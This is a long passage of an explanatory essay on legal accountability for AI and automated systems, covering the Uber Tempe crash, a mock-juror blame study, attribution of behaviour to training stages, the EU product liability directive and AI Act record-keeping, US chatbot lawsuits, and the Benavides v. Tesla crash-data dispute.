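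Uber had plenty of warning. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and its training course used dummies to simulate them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. But it had no safety division or formal safety plan, and about five months before the crash it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

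Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to watch a system less closely when it rarely fails. Uber could have predicted this, which makes it more to blame for its weak supervision, but that doesn't excuse Vasquez for watching television when her job was to monitor the road.

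The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages, so responsibility had to be decided elsewhere. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings about the company's safety culture. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

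The criminal courts punished only the person nearest the machine, as Elish would have predicted. Tempe is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, however, because Vasquez had real control and could probably have stopped the car. The stronger complaint is that nobody else faced a charge. Different people at Uber may have approved the braking delay, the smaller crews and the rare video checks, and it is hard to convict a company when its failures are spread among several people.

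### When jurors blame the AI itself

Vasquez was a person and Uber a company, so a court could deal with either. Jurors may also want to blame the software, which cannot be a defendant. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked where that blame goes. (This is a different team from the Nguyen and colleagues who studied models' stated reasons.)

Researchers recruited 199 Americans online to act as mock jurors. Each read two of four short scenarios, which involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

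Of the 190 people who passed the attention checks on both scenarios, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. Three of the jurors who judged the leaked manuscript each began by assigning 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The table gives their second answers and, as an illustration, how much a victim who had lost $100,000 would recover under each answer if the user had no money. Both calculations deduct the victim's own share.

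| Juror | Victim | Deployer | User | Victim gets if the deployer pays only its own share | Victim gets if the deployer must also cover the user's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The first juror assigned all the AI's fault to the deployer. The second scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, so the user's 35%, for example, became 35/85, or 41%. The third gave the victim and the user more than their proportional shares and cut the deployer's.

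Whether the second juror shifted blame unfairly depends on who should have received the AI's 15%. If the deployer should have absorbed all of it, some blame "leaked" to the victim and the user. By this measure, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 cases (73%) in which a juror had blamed the AI. If the other parties' shares should have grown in proportion, the second juror did nothing unfair, and leakage occurred in 26 of 95 cases (27%). This second count excludes two cases in which the AI got all the blame, because there were no other shares to scale up. The two percentages measure the same behaviour against different standards, so they are not the ends of a margin of error.

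An employer generally takes on all of an employee's share of fault, so treating the AI like an employee would support the 73% figure. American courts usually divide the share of a defendant who can't pay among the others in proportion to their fault, which supports the 27% figure. The 73% also includes some jurors who may have had good reason to move the AI's fault to the user, because in two of the scenarios the deployer did nothing to cause the harm.

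These results cannot show how often blame would shift this way in a real trial. The participants read a paragraph and answered without hearing witnesses or lawyers, or arguing with other jurors. The first question let them blame the AI, which a real verdict form would not do. The study also had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI included both times, so some of the changes may just be people answering slightly differently the second time. The researchers ignored very small changes, but this only partly addresses the problem.

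The last two columns of the table show why the rule for dividing payment may matter more than the jurors' percentages. Nguyen and colleagues recommend "joint and several liability" for careless deployers and users of generative AI, which would let the victim collect the full award from either one. They also tested whether jurors who knew the financial consequences would adjust their findings to help the victim. After jurors learned of a rule that depended on a legal threshold, only 10 of 258 answers crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. The recommended rule would not help when blame shifts to the victim alone, as it did in 23 of the 97 cases.

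Other experiments the researchers cite have produced mixed results on whether people blame the nearest human more than the machine. Awad and colleagues found that when a human driver and an automated one both made mistakes, people blamed the automated one less. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more across the situations they tested. Elish's pattern may therefore depend a good deal on the case.

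### Whether explanations move the blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that explanations, which are supposed to help trace responsibility back to people, can make this harder in two ways.

Explanations can shift blame onto the system or onto the people it makes decisions about. People judge wrongdoers partly by their reasons, so software that appears to give reasons may seem to have acted on purpose and to deserve blame, and people may then overlook its developers. A counterfactual explanation, such as "with a higher income, you would have got the loan", can suggest that the applicant controlled the result. In the triage case, "With chest pain entered, she would have been in category 2" might lead a listener to wonder why the woman never mentioned chest pain, even though she had none.

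Developers choose what kind of explanation a system gives, so they could exploit both effects. Lima and colleagues based this argument on earlier research on blame and did not test it directly. Some of that research found that people blame AI systems, but this does not show that an explanation increases that blame.

Later experiments count against the first half of the argument. For *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha ran three studies with a total of 1,153 participants. Explainability made no difference to how much people blamed the AI system, its developers or its users. The mock-juror study offers a little more evidence, since people who thought everyday AI systems could plan and control themselves were at most slightly more inclined to blame the AI in the scenarios.

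The worry that blame will shift to victims has more support, although the mock jurors shifted blame without seeing any explanation from the AI. A company that chooses its explanations after a complaint could still try to use them to encourage this shift, so a forum should ask why the company chose a counterfactual about the victim's behaviour and not one about its own design.

### Which company's training caused the behaviour

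Companies can also blame one another when a system they developed in stages turns out to be dangerous. For example, one company may train a general model, a second may fine-tune it for medicine and a third may adapt it for a particular hospital.

An investigator may first have to find out whose model was involved. In *Matching Pairs*, Foley, Rawat and colleagues (2023) correctly traced 8 out of 10 fine-tuned language models to the models they came from. This was an early attempt on older models, and it did not show which company's training had caused any particular behaviour.

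Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, take up that second problem. They define the effect of a training stage as

effect = score of the actual model − score of the model without that stage

The score can be any measure of behaviour, such as the probability the model gives to a certain output. An investigator may not need a special method for the last stage. The model without that stage is the one the last company started with, so if somebody kept a copy, the investigator can give both versions the same prompts and compare the answers.

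Earlier stages are harder, because removing one would have changed everything after it. The direct test is to retrain the model without it, which can be very expensive. Zhang and colleagues estimate the result instead:

1. Record how much each step in the stage changed the model's weights.
2. Estimate how each later training step would have enlarged or reduced that difference.
3. Estimate how much the remaining difference affects the score, and add up the results for all the steps in the stage.

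Suppose a training step changes one weight by 2, and each later step reduces the difference by 10%. After ten steps, the remaining difference is 2 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.70, so most of the first company's influence has gone. But if each later step increases the difference by 1%, after 1,000 steps it is about 21,000 times as large, and a small error in the estimate grows with it. Zhang and colleagues show that the possible error increases exponentially with the amount of training that follows. The method is therefore least reliable for early stages of unstable training, which is a problem when the general model was trained first.

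They checked their estimates by retraining small models with a stage left out. A correlation of 1 would mean the estimates rose and fell exactly in line with the real effects. For a language model that detected toxic comments, the correlations ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 across three stages. For a model that classified photographs of faces, they ranged from 0.55 for the first stage to 0.84 for the last. In a separate test with deliberately poisoned data, the method was worse at finding the poisoned data when it was spread evenly through the training.

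The method needs more than a copy of the finished weights. Zhang and colleagues assume the investigator has a record of the weights throughout training, the settings, and the internal state of the software that updates the weights. The second step also depends on the data used in later training. To measure the first company's effect, an investigator would therefore need records from the companies that came after it, and those companies may be on opposite sides of the lawsuit. Saved copies from a few points in training might allow a rougher estimate.

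It is not yet clear whether the method can work on large models. The amount of computing required also limits research on the related problem of tracing behaviour to individual training examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared 12 methods on models with at most 8 billion parameters, and looked only at a form of fine-tuning that takes little computing and leaves most of the weights unchanged.

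Even a perfect estimate would have the weakness of a but-for test. If two companies trained the model on the same bad medical advice, removing either company's stage might change nothing, as with the borrower whose low income and high debt were each enough for a refusal. Zhang and colleagues call their measure an "accountability" score, but it measures only causal contribution, as does Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. A company whose stage scores highly may have had no reason to suspect its data, while another may have known about the problem and passed the model on.

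### Colorado's rule of relative fault

According to Nguyen and colleagues, a 2026 Colorado law that replaced the state's earlier AI Act divides responsibility among developers and deployers based on their relative fault. The rule applies to claims under the state's antidiscrimination law over consequential decisions that certain automated systems materially influenced.

Suppose a court finds that a lender's software discriminated against an applicant, sets the loss at $100,000, and puts 70% of the fault on the developer and 30% on the lender. Their shares would be $70,000 and $30,000. The percentages are harder to determine. Thousands of inputs and outputs might prove that the software refused one group more often, but the refusals could look the same whether the developer had trained the model on biased data or the lender had set an unsuitable cut-off.

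To tell these apart, the court would want the scores from before the lender applied its cut-off. To judge fault, it would also want the developer's test results and any guidance the developer gave the lender about safe settings. A developer that had warned against that cut-off should bear a smaller share of the responsibility. The warning would probably be in the contract or the manual.

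## Liability that does not depend on proving fault

Under a rule like Colorado's, a court still has to find out who was at fault. Other rules make a company pay for harm even if it took all reasonable care. The 2026 conference paper *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?* separates the question of who is to blame from the question of who owes compensation, and adds that answering one does not settle the other.

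A defendant can be negligent and still owe no compensation, as the English case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969) shows. Three night watchmen came to a casualty department vomiting after drinking tea, and the doctor on duty told the nurse by telephone to send them home. One died of arsenic poisoning a few hours later. The judge found the doctor negligent but rejected the widow's claim because her husband would probably have died before anyone could give him the antidote. Similarly, the triage company might deserve severe criticism for ignoring complaints but owe the woman nothing if her artery had closed too early for a higher ranking to help.

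In 1995, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the case of a nine-year-old girl who was injured when a mineral water bottle with a hairline crack exploded. The court held that the producer could be liable without being at fault, even if no available inspection would have found the crack.

In a negligence claim, the court orders compensation because it finds fault, so the questions of who is at fault and who must pay are independent only where the law imposes liability without fault. The answers to both also usually depend on causation, as the widow found. But ordinary people seem to distinguish between the two questions. Nguyen and colleagues cite a survey in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

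An opaque model makes blame harder to assign because its developers can say they did not foresee what it would do. If the law doesn't require fault, that excuse is mostly irrelevant, although opacity can still make it hard to prove that the model was defective or caused the injury.

### What a claimant must still prove

Strict liability is a duty to compensate people for harm even if you weren't careless. Courts have long applied it to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives or keeping a tiger. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed treating the training and deployment of some advanced AI systems the same way, which would extend the rule considerably.

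In a product liability claim, the claimant also has to prove that the product was defective. American lawyers distinguish manufacturing defects, where one item differs from its intended design, from design defects and inadequate warnings. The cracked bottle had a manufacturing defect. Copies of a program are normally identical, so most claims about AI will concern its design or its warnings.

| What the claimant must prove | Dangerous activity | Defective product | What the input-output record can show |
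|---|---|---|---|
| The defendant's role | Yes | Yes | Perhaps the system's name, but seldom every company behind it |
| Injury or loss | Yes | Yes | Very little, unless the loss is something like deleted files |
| A defect | No | Yes | Sometimes a pattern of errors; one error is rarely enough |
| A causal link | Yes | Yes | Often the link from input to output, but little about the injury |
| Carelessness | No | No, though design claims can come close | Not needed |

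In many American states, the woman would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have made the triage tool safer. To show this, she would need the company's records of the other versions it tried, much as she would in a negligence case.

California's rule is more favorable to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This could help the families suing OpenAI in San Francisco, but they would still have to prove causation.

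### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless it is developed or supplied commercially.

Information is not a product, so nobody can use these rules to sue over the content of an e-book. How they apply to a chatbot's replies is less clear. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The court applied the old rules and held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot is software, and the directive's preamble makes manufacturers liable if they design a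 product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour does harm. If a chatbot gave the same advice, the company could still argue that the reader's complaint was about information rather than the software.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination by themselves. A woman with heart damage could therefore claim, but someone in Moffatt's position, who had only lost money, could not.

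A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider:

- how people will foreseeably use the product, including the foreseeable behaviour of children and reasonable kinds of misuse
- any ability the product has to keep learning after its release
- whether a product meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so (a triage tool arguably belongs in this group)

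A warning doesn't excuse an otherwise defective product, but releasing a safer version later doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective. The preamble also allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If courts apply this to software, one successful claim could help everyone harmed by the same version.

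The claimant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. But once the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can also make the company present the evidence in a form people can understand, which may mean compiling new documents. Trade secrets don't automatically prevent disclosure, but the court can limit who sees them.

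The court must also presume some facts unless the company disproves them.

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| A defect | The company fails to disclose evidence as required, the product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or an obvious malfunction caused the damage |
| A causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that the missing element is likely |

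The presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove matters most when the model is opaque. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of technology that can make proof too difficult, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. Opacity can therefore be a reason to help the claimant, although pessimists think it makes accountability impossible.

How much the presumption helps a claimant depends on the country's normal standard of proof. Suppose experts put the chance that a defect caused an injury at 60%. A court that usually requires a high degree of probability would reject the claim without the presumption, but might accept it with the presumption. A court that asks only whether causation is more likely than not would accept the claim either way.

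A company can avoid liability by proving that even the most advanced knowledge of the time would not have revealed the defect. What its own staff knew makes no difference to this defence. It generally can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from software it still controlled.

### Where the directive applies

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that go on the market or into service from that date. An older AI system can come under the new rules if an update or the system's continued learning substantially modifies it.

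Many governments were slow to write the directive into national law. With less than four months left before the deadline, the law firm survey in Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps and five had made no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. On 4 December, Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, found no sign that Austria's government had sent a bill to parliament.

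A state's delay in writing the directive into national law can hurt claimants, because a directive does not by itself bind private companies. Judges must interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as they can, and the late state may owe compensation. Apart from these protections, someone suing a software company could be left with the old rules.

The national laws will differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Proposals in Finland and Sweden also use a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties", and courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

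The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people whose claims do depend on fault. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement. People with purely financial losses therefore still rely mostly on national law.

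### A claim against a company that refuses to disclose

Suppose the triage case happens in a member state that has adopted the directive, and the software company first sold this version of the tool in 2027. The woman sues the company for the damage to her heart.

1. She proves the damage with her medical records.
2. She shows that her claim is plausible, using the input-output record and the tool's explanation. A cardiologist adds that relying on chest pain is risky with women, and that her symptoms called for an urgent test.
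3. She asks for the company's test results on women, its records of other versions and any complaints from hospitals. She also asks for all the source code, but the court finds that disproportionate.
4. The company objects that its test results are trade secrets. The court offers to let only the lawyers and one expert see them, and the company still refuses.
5. The court presumes that the tool was defective. She doesn't have to find the flaw.
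6. She presents evidence of causation. The hospital's records show that category 2 patients saw a doctor within 15 minutes that afternoon, and the cardiologist thinks that treatment at that point would have prevented most of the damage.
7. The company tries to rebut her case, perhaps with a scan suggesting that the artery had closed long before she arrived.
8. If the rebuttal fails, the company pays for all the damage. The nurse's acceptance of the ranking doesn't reduce what it owes her, though it may try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.

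The input-output record is most useful for making the claim plausible, which takes much less evidence than proving a defect. If the company then refuses to disclose evidence, that refusal can help establish the defect, as an explanation of the model might otherwise have done.

Causation could be more contentious than the list suggests. The court may presume a causal link if the damage is typical of the defect, but when a company discloses nothing, the court may not know which defect it is presuming. Heart damage after a delay, for example, is typical of a tool that neglects women's symptoms but not of one that leaks patients' data. The presumption for excessively difficult cases doesn't fit well either, because it applies "despite the disclosure of evidence", and here the company disclosed none. A sensible court would not let the company gain from its own refusal, but the company's lawyers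 could still contest causation on these grounds.

### Chatbots as products in American courts

American product liability comes mainly from state law, and courts have traditionally applied it to goods, not services. The leading decision on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had allegedly become obsessed with chatbots on Character.AI and told them about his suicidal thoughts. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that the company argued the strict liability claim should be dismissed because its chatbot was software, not a tangible good. The court refused to dismiss the claim in a ruling on 21 May 2025.

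According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025), the court treated the chatbot app as a product only so far as the alleged defect came from its design. The ruling did not cover ideas or expression. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) traces this reasoning to lawsuits over social media addiction, in which companies had also argued that their platforms were services. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe a "switch in mindset from service to product".

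A harmful reply is expression, so a family relying on product liability has to connect the reply to a design choice, such as letting a child continue a conversation about suicide without any intervention. The transcript may show that there was no intervention, but it won't show whether the company had a workable safeguard and left it out.

The line between design and expression is also harder to draw for a chatbot than for a social media platform. A platform can change its notifications without changing what people post. But training a chatbot to agree less with its users changes what it writes, so a complaint about its design is partly a complaint about its words.

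*Garcia* has not been tested much. The ruling was on a motion to dismiss, so the judge did not decide whether the app was defective. In July 2025 the court refused to certify the decision for an early appeal, according to the National Law Review. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury reached a verdict.

The same dispute is now before the court in San Francisco, where OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service". According to the National Law Review, that description would be "dispositive" if the court accepted it. It could end the strict product liability claims. The families could still sue for negligence, but they would need much more evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew and did.

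OpenAI also raises a constitutional free speech defence in the suit over the Florida State University shooting. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow has asked the court to reject it. In *Garcia*, the judge declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

### Whether companies should pay without fault

One objection to liability without fault is that it discourages useful systems. Suppose a triage tool prevents 30 injuries a year and causes 10, each costing $100,000. It does $3 million of good and $1 million of harm. The company selling it could pay for the harm and still make a profit if hospitals paid enough for the tool. But much of the benefit may go to patients and insurers, so hospitals might not pay enough, and the company could withdraw a useful tool. Under a negligence rule, a careful company could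 keep selling it, but the ten injured people would bear their own losses.

Injured people must still prove a defect, which weakens this objection because the company wouldn't automatically have to pay for all ten injuries. Small companies may still worry. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app, argues that the EU's new liability rules matter more for small software firms than its AI Act does. The directive lets a small software maker agree with a larger manufacturer that the manufacturer won't try to recover its costs from the software maker, but the injured person can still sue either of them. The Commission doesn't have to report on the directive's costs and benefits, or on whether companies can get insurance, until December 2030. For now there is little evidence about how many useful products the directive will discourage.

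Claimants who don't have to prove fault may still be unable to prove causation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, partly because it is hard to trace harm to particular design choices. Presumptions help only some of these claimants. In the earlier example, a chatbot had caused 4 of 12 cases of a harm, but nobody could tell which 4. If each person lost $300,000, the chatbot did $1.2 million of damage.

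| Rule | Each of the 12 receives | The company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Causation must be more likely than not | $0 | $0 |
| The court presumes causation and the company can't rebut it | $300,000 | $3.6 million |
| Payment in proportion to the probability | $100,000 | $1.2 million |

Only proportional payment gives the right total, but it still gives four people too little and pays eight for harm that the chatbot didn't cause. Courts rarely divide awards this way. A one-in-three chance is probably not "likely" enough for the EU's presumption in difficult cases, so these claimants might well get nothing. The directive allows governments to set up compensation schemes for people harmed by defective products when no company can be held liable, but it doesn't require them to.

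When a company pays without being found at fault, its conduct can also go unexamined. In the worked claim, the woman wins because the company hides its documents, so she never learns whether it ignored complaints from other hospitals. The company may have calculated that losing her case would cost less than giving useful evidence to forty other patients. Many people harmed by medical treatment want an explanation more than money, and for them this would be a poor result.

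She could also sue for negligence, which the directive still allows, but the company could offer to settle. Uber quickly settled with Elaine Herzberg's family, but a federal agency kept investigating for another 20 months, and the public learned from that investigation how the company had supervised its operators.

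## Who keeps the evidence, who can demand it and who judges

The NTSB could keep investigating Uber after the settlement because Congress had given it that job decades earlier. It had legal powers, trained staff and established ways of judging a company's conduct. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (Johnson, 2022) argues that accountability depends on arrangements like these, and that making an algorithm transparent does not create them.

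Johnson starts from Bovens's definition of accountability but thinks it describes only relationships that already exist. She sees accountability as a social practice that people have to build. It needs actors who owe an account, forums that can ask for one, shared norms, and sanctions. The actors are the people and organisations that design and use an algorithm, not the algorithm itself.

Johnson draws a comparison with a bridge collapse. If investigators find that one beam failed, they then ask whether the manufacturer made it badly, the engineers specified the wrong size, the builders installed it wrongly or somebody let too much traffic onto the bridge. Each question has a known standard and a party who should have met it. In the triage case, finding that the tool gave too much weight to chest pain is like finding the failed beam. But people agree much less about how many women's heart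 attacks a triage tool may miss, or how closely a nurse should check its rankings. Johnson thought this lack of norms was perhaps the most striking feature of algorithmic accountability.

Transparency can still help. Johnson thinks people can gradually create a duty to explain by demanding explanations, even if the company denies that it owes them anything. If hospitals kept asking every triage company for its results on women, companies might eventually publish them routinely. That would take years, but legislation can be quicker, and the EU's AI Act is meant to set many of the missing norms at once.

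### What the AI Act makes companies keep

The Act's main record-keeping duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Annex I covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act calls the developer the "provider".

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | When or for how long |
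|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Provider | Write technical documentation | Before release, with updates |
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Keep the documentation | Ten years after release |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls | At least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls, and tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents | At least six months for logs; immediately for incidents |
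| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Normally within 15 days, or 10 after a death |

The documentation is probably the best evidence of fault. It must cover the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is meant to optimise, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. Such records could have shown why the developer of the American health software chose to predict patients' costs.

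The logs may contain less than an investigator hopes for. Under AI Act Explorer's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must allow automatic recording of "events", but the Act sets detailed minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. A triage company could argue that it complies by logging times, software versions and error messages, even if it leaves out the nurse's entries and the category.

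Agents make this harder. Mahale cites a survey that found no agreed definitions for measuring how well an agent's records trace what it did. The records the Act requires also would not show which of the competing measures a company had used to identify the decisive step.

Six months is also short because, under the EU's product liability rules, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. By the time they sue, the hospital may have lawfully deleted the log. Companies also have some reason to keep little in the first place. Flux Point Studios, a software company, describes the conservative approach as logging what the Act's stated purposes require and "no more", and replacing names with pseudonyms where possible.

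Incident reports could preserve some of this evidence. The marked-up law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, including death or serious damage to someone's health. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists accountability and early detection of risks among the aims of reporting. A provider must investigate the incident, but until it has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. This should stop the provider from removing evidence by patching the system.

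The duty to report under Article 73 works only if someone connects the harm to the AI system. When a patient collapses in a crowded waiting room, staff may blame the crowding rather than the system. Medical devices have their own reporting rules, which largely replace Article 73.

### A right to an explanation without the records behind it

Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain every article in the table except Article 73. They will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. According to the preamble, the EU postponed them because the technical standards (norms, in Johnson's terms) and the national authorities that were to enforce the rules (forums) were late.

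The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The article lets a person ask the deployer for an explanation if a decision based on an Annex III system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

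Mahale points out that this leaves a gap of at least 16 months in which people have a right to an explanation, but the duties to keep the logs and documents that could support it are not in force. If the woman in the triage case asked a European hospital for an explanation today, the hospital could repeat the tool's statement about blood pressure and chest pain. The AI Act would not yet require the hospital to have a log that anyone could use to check that statement.

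The right may be even weaker. Article 111(2), also amended, covers high-risk systems that were already on the market before the postponed rules start to apply. The Act will cover their operators only if the systems' designs later change significantly. That includes every system in use today, so a hospital could argue that Article 86 does not yet bind it. The woman's lawyer could reply that the legislators listed the parts they wanted to postpone and left Article 86 out. Both arguments are plausible, and a court may have to decide. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

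Incident reporting has a similar problem. The amended law does not list Article 73 among the postponed parts, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says reporting will start only in December 2027 and August 2028. The bank may be right in practice, because the rules for classifying a system as high-risk do not apply until then.

### The privacy cost of keeping conversations

A complete record helps investigators, but it also exposes the people in it. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes a teenager who sued four social media companies over addiction and mental health problems. The defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a conversation where he asked what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. His lawyer said the messages did not affect the outcome. Even so, someone who sues over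 psychological harm may have to let the defendant's experts read things they never told a therapist.

Conversations with a chatbot generally lack the legal protection that covers conversations with a lawyer or doctor. A Washington Post review, reported by TechSpot, found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years. There were probably more, because much evidence never becomes public. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and police in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. These accounts belong to a tiny share of its users, but a user cannot know in advance whether a conversation will become evidence.

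A lawsuit can also affect people who aren't involved in it. In May 2025 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted, because news publishers suing over copyright might need them. OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended that September.

Companies can reduce the privacy risk by keeping some parts of the record longer than others. A model's version, settings and system prompt usually contain little about the user, so a company could keep them for years. It could delete the conversations themselves after a few months unless somebody complains or the software flags a danger. The weakness of this approach is that families sometimes discover a harmful conversation long after it took place. If users could download a complete copy of their conversations, including the technical details, some of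 the evidence would survive without the company storing everyone's conversations indefinitely.

### Explanations and trade secrets: the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people an older right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this right requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that the customer was not creditworthy enough.

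The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, easy-to-understand explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

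That last suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation, so the company could still pick one that suits it. The words "actually applied" matter more because they require the explanation to be faithful. The customer usually cannot check this from a single refusal.

The court's rule on trade secrets partly solves this problem. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. National law may not automatically refuse access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The authority can therefore compare the explanation with the real method even if the customer cannot, provided it has staff who know how.

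The ruling may not help the woman in the triage case, because this GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and the hospital would say that the nurse made the decision. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if somebody else relies on it heavily. Her lawyer would therefore need evidence of how often nurses at the hospital changed the tool's rankings.

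American law has no general equivalent, though particular laws, such as those on credit, require reasons. Most people who want more information than a company chooses to give have to sue. *AI's growing due process problem* (Rane, 2025) argues that due process in the United States includes the right to understand the reasons for certain major decisions and to contest them openly, and that the spread of AI is eroding people's ability to do so.

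### Recovering the crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit lets people demand evidence, but that may not be enough if the company says the evidence is missing. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

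Within minutes the car had sent a file of crash data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. When the victims' side asked for the file, Tesla said it did not have the data. In 2024 an expert working for the plaintiffs recovered the file from the car's Autopilot computer, where traces of the deleted copy had survived. The data helped the plaintiffs' experts reconstruct what the car had detected before the impact. Tesla denied hiding anything deliberately.

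On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set the compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

and added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal.

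The verdict does not show how much the missing data influenced the jury. The jurors also heard about Tesla's marketing, its warnings and the design of Autopilot, and McGee had admitted that he was not watching the road. But the plaintiffs would have had a harder time showing what the software detected if the expert had not recovered the file.

They could recover it because the car's computer still existed, outside Tesla's control. Someone harmed by a chatbot rarely has anything similar. The complete record is on the company's servers, and if the company says part of it is missing, the user has no chip to examine. A saved copy of the conversation would help, but would not include the system prompt or the safety software's warnings.

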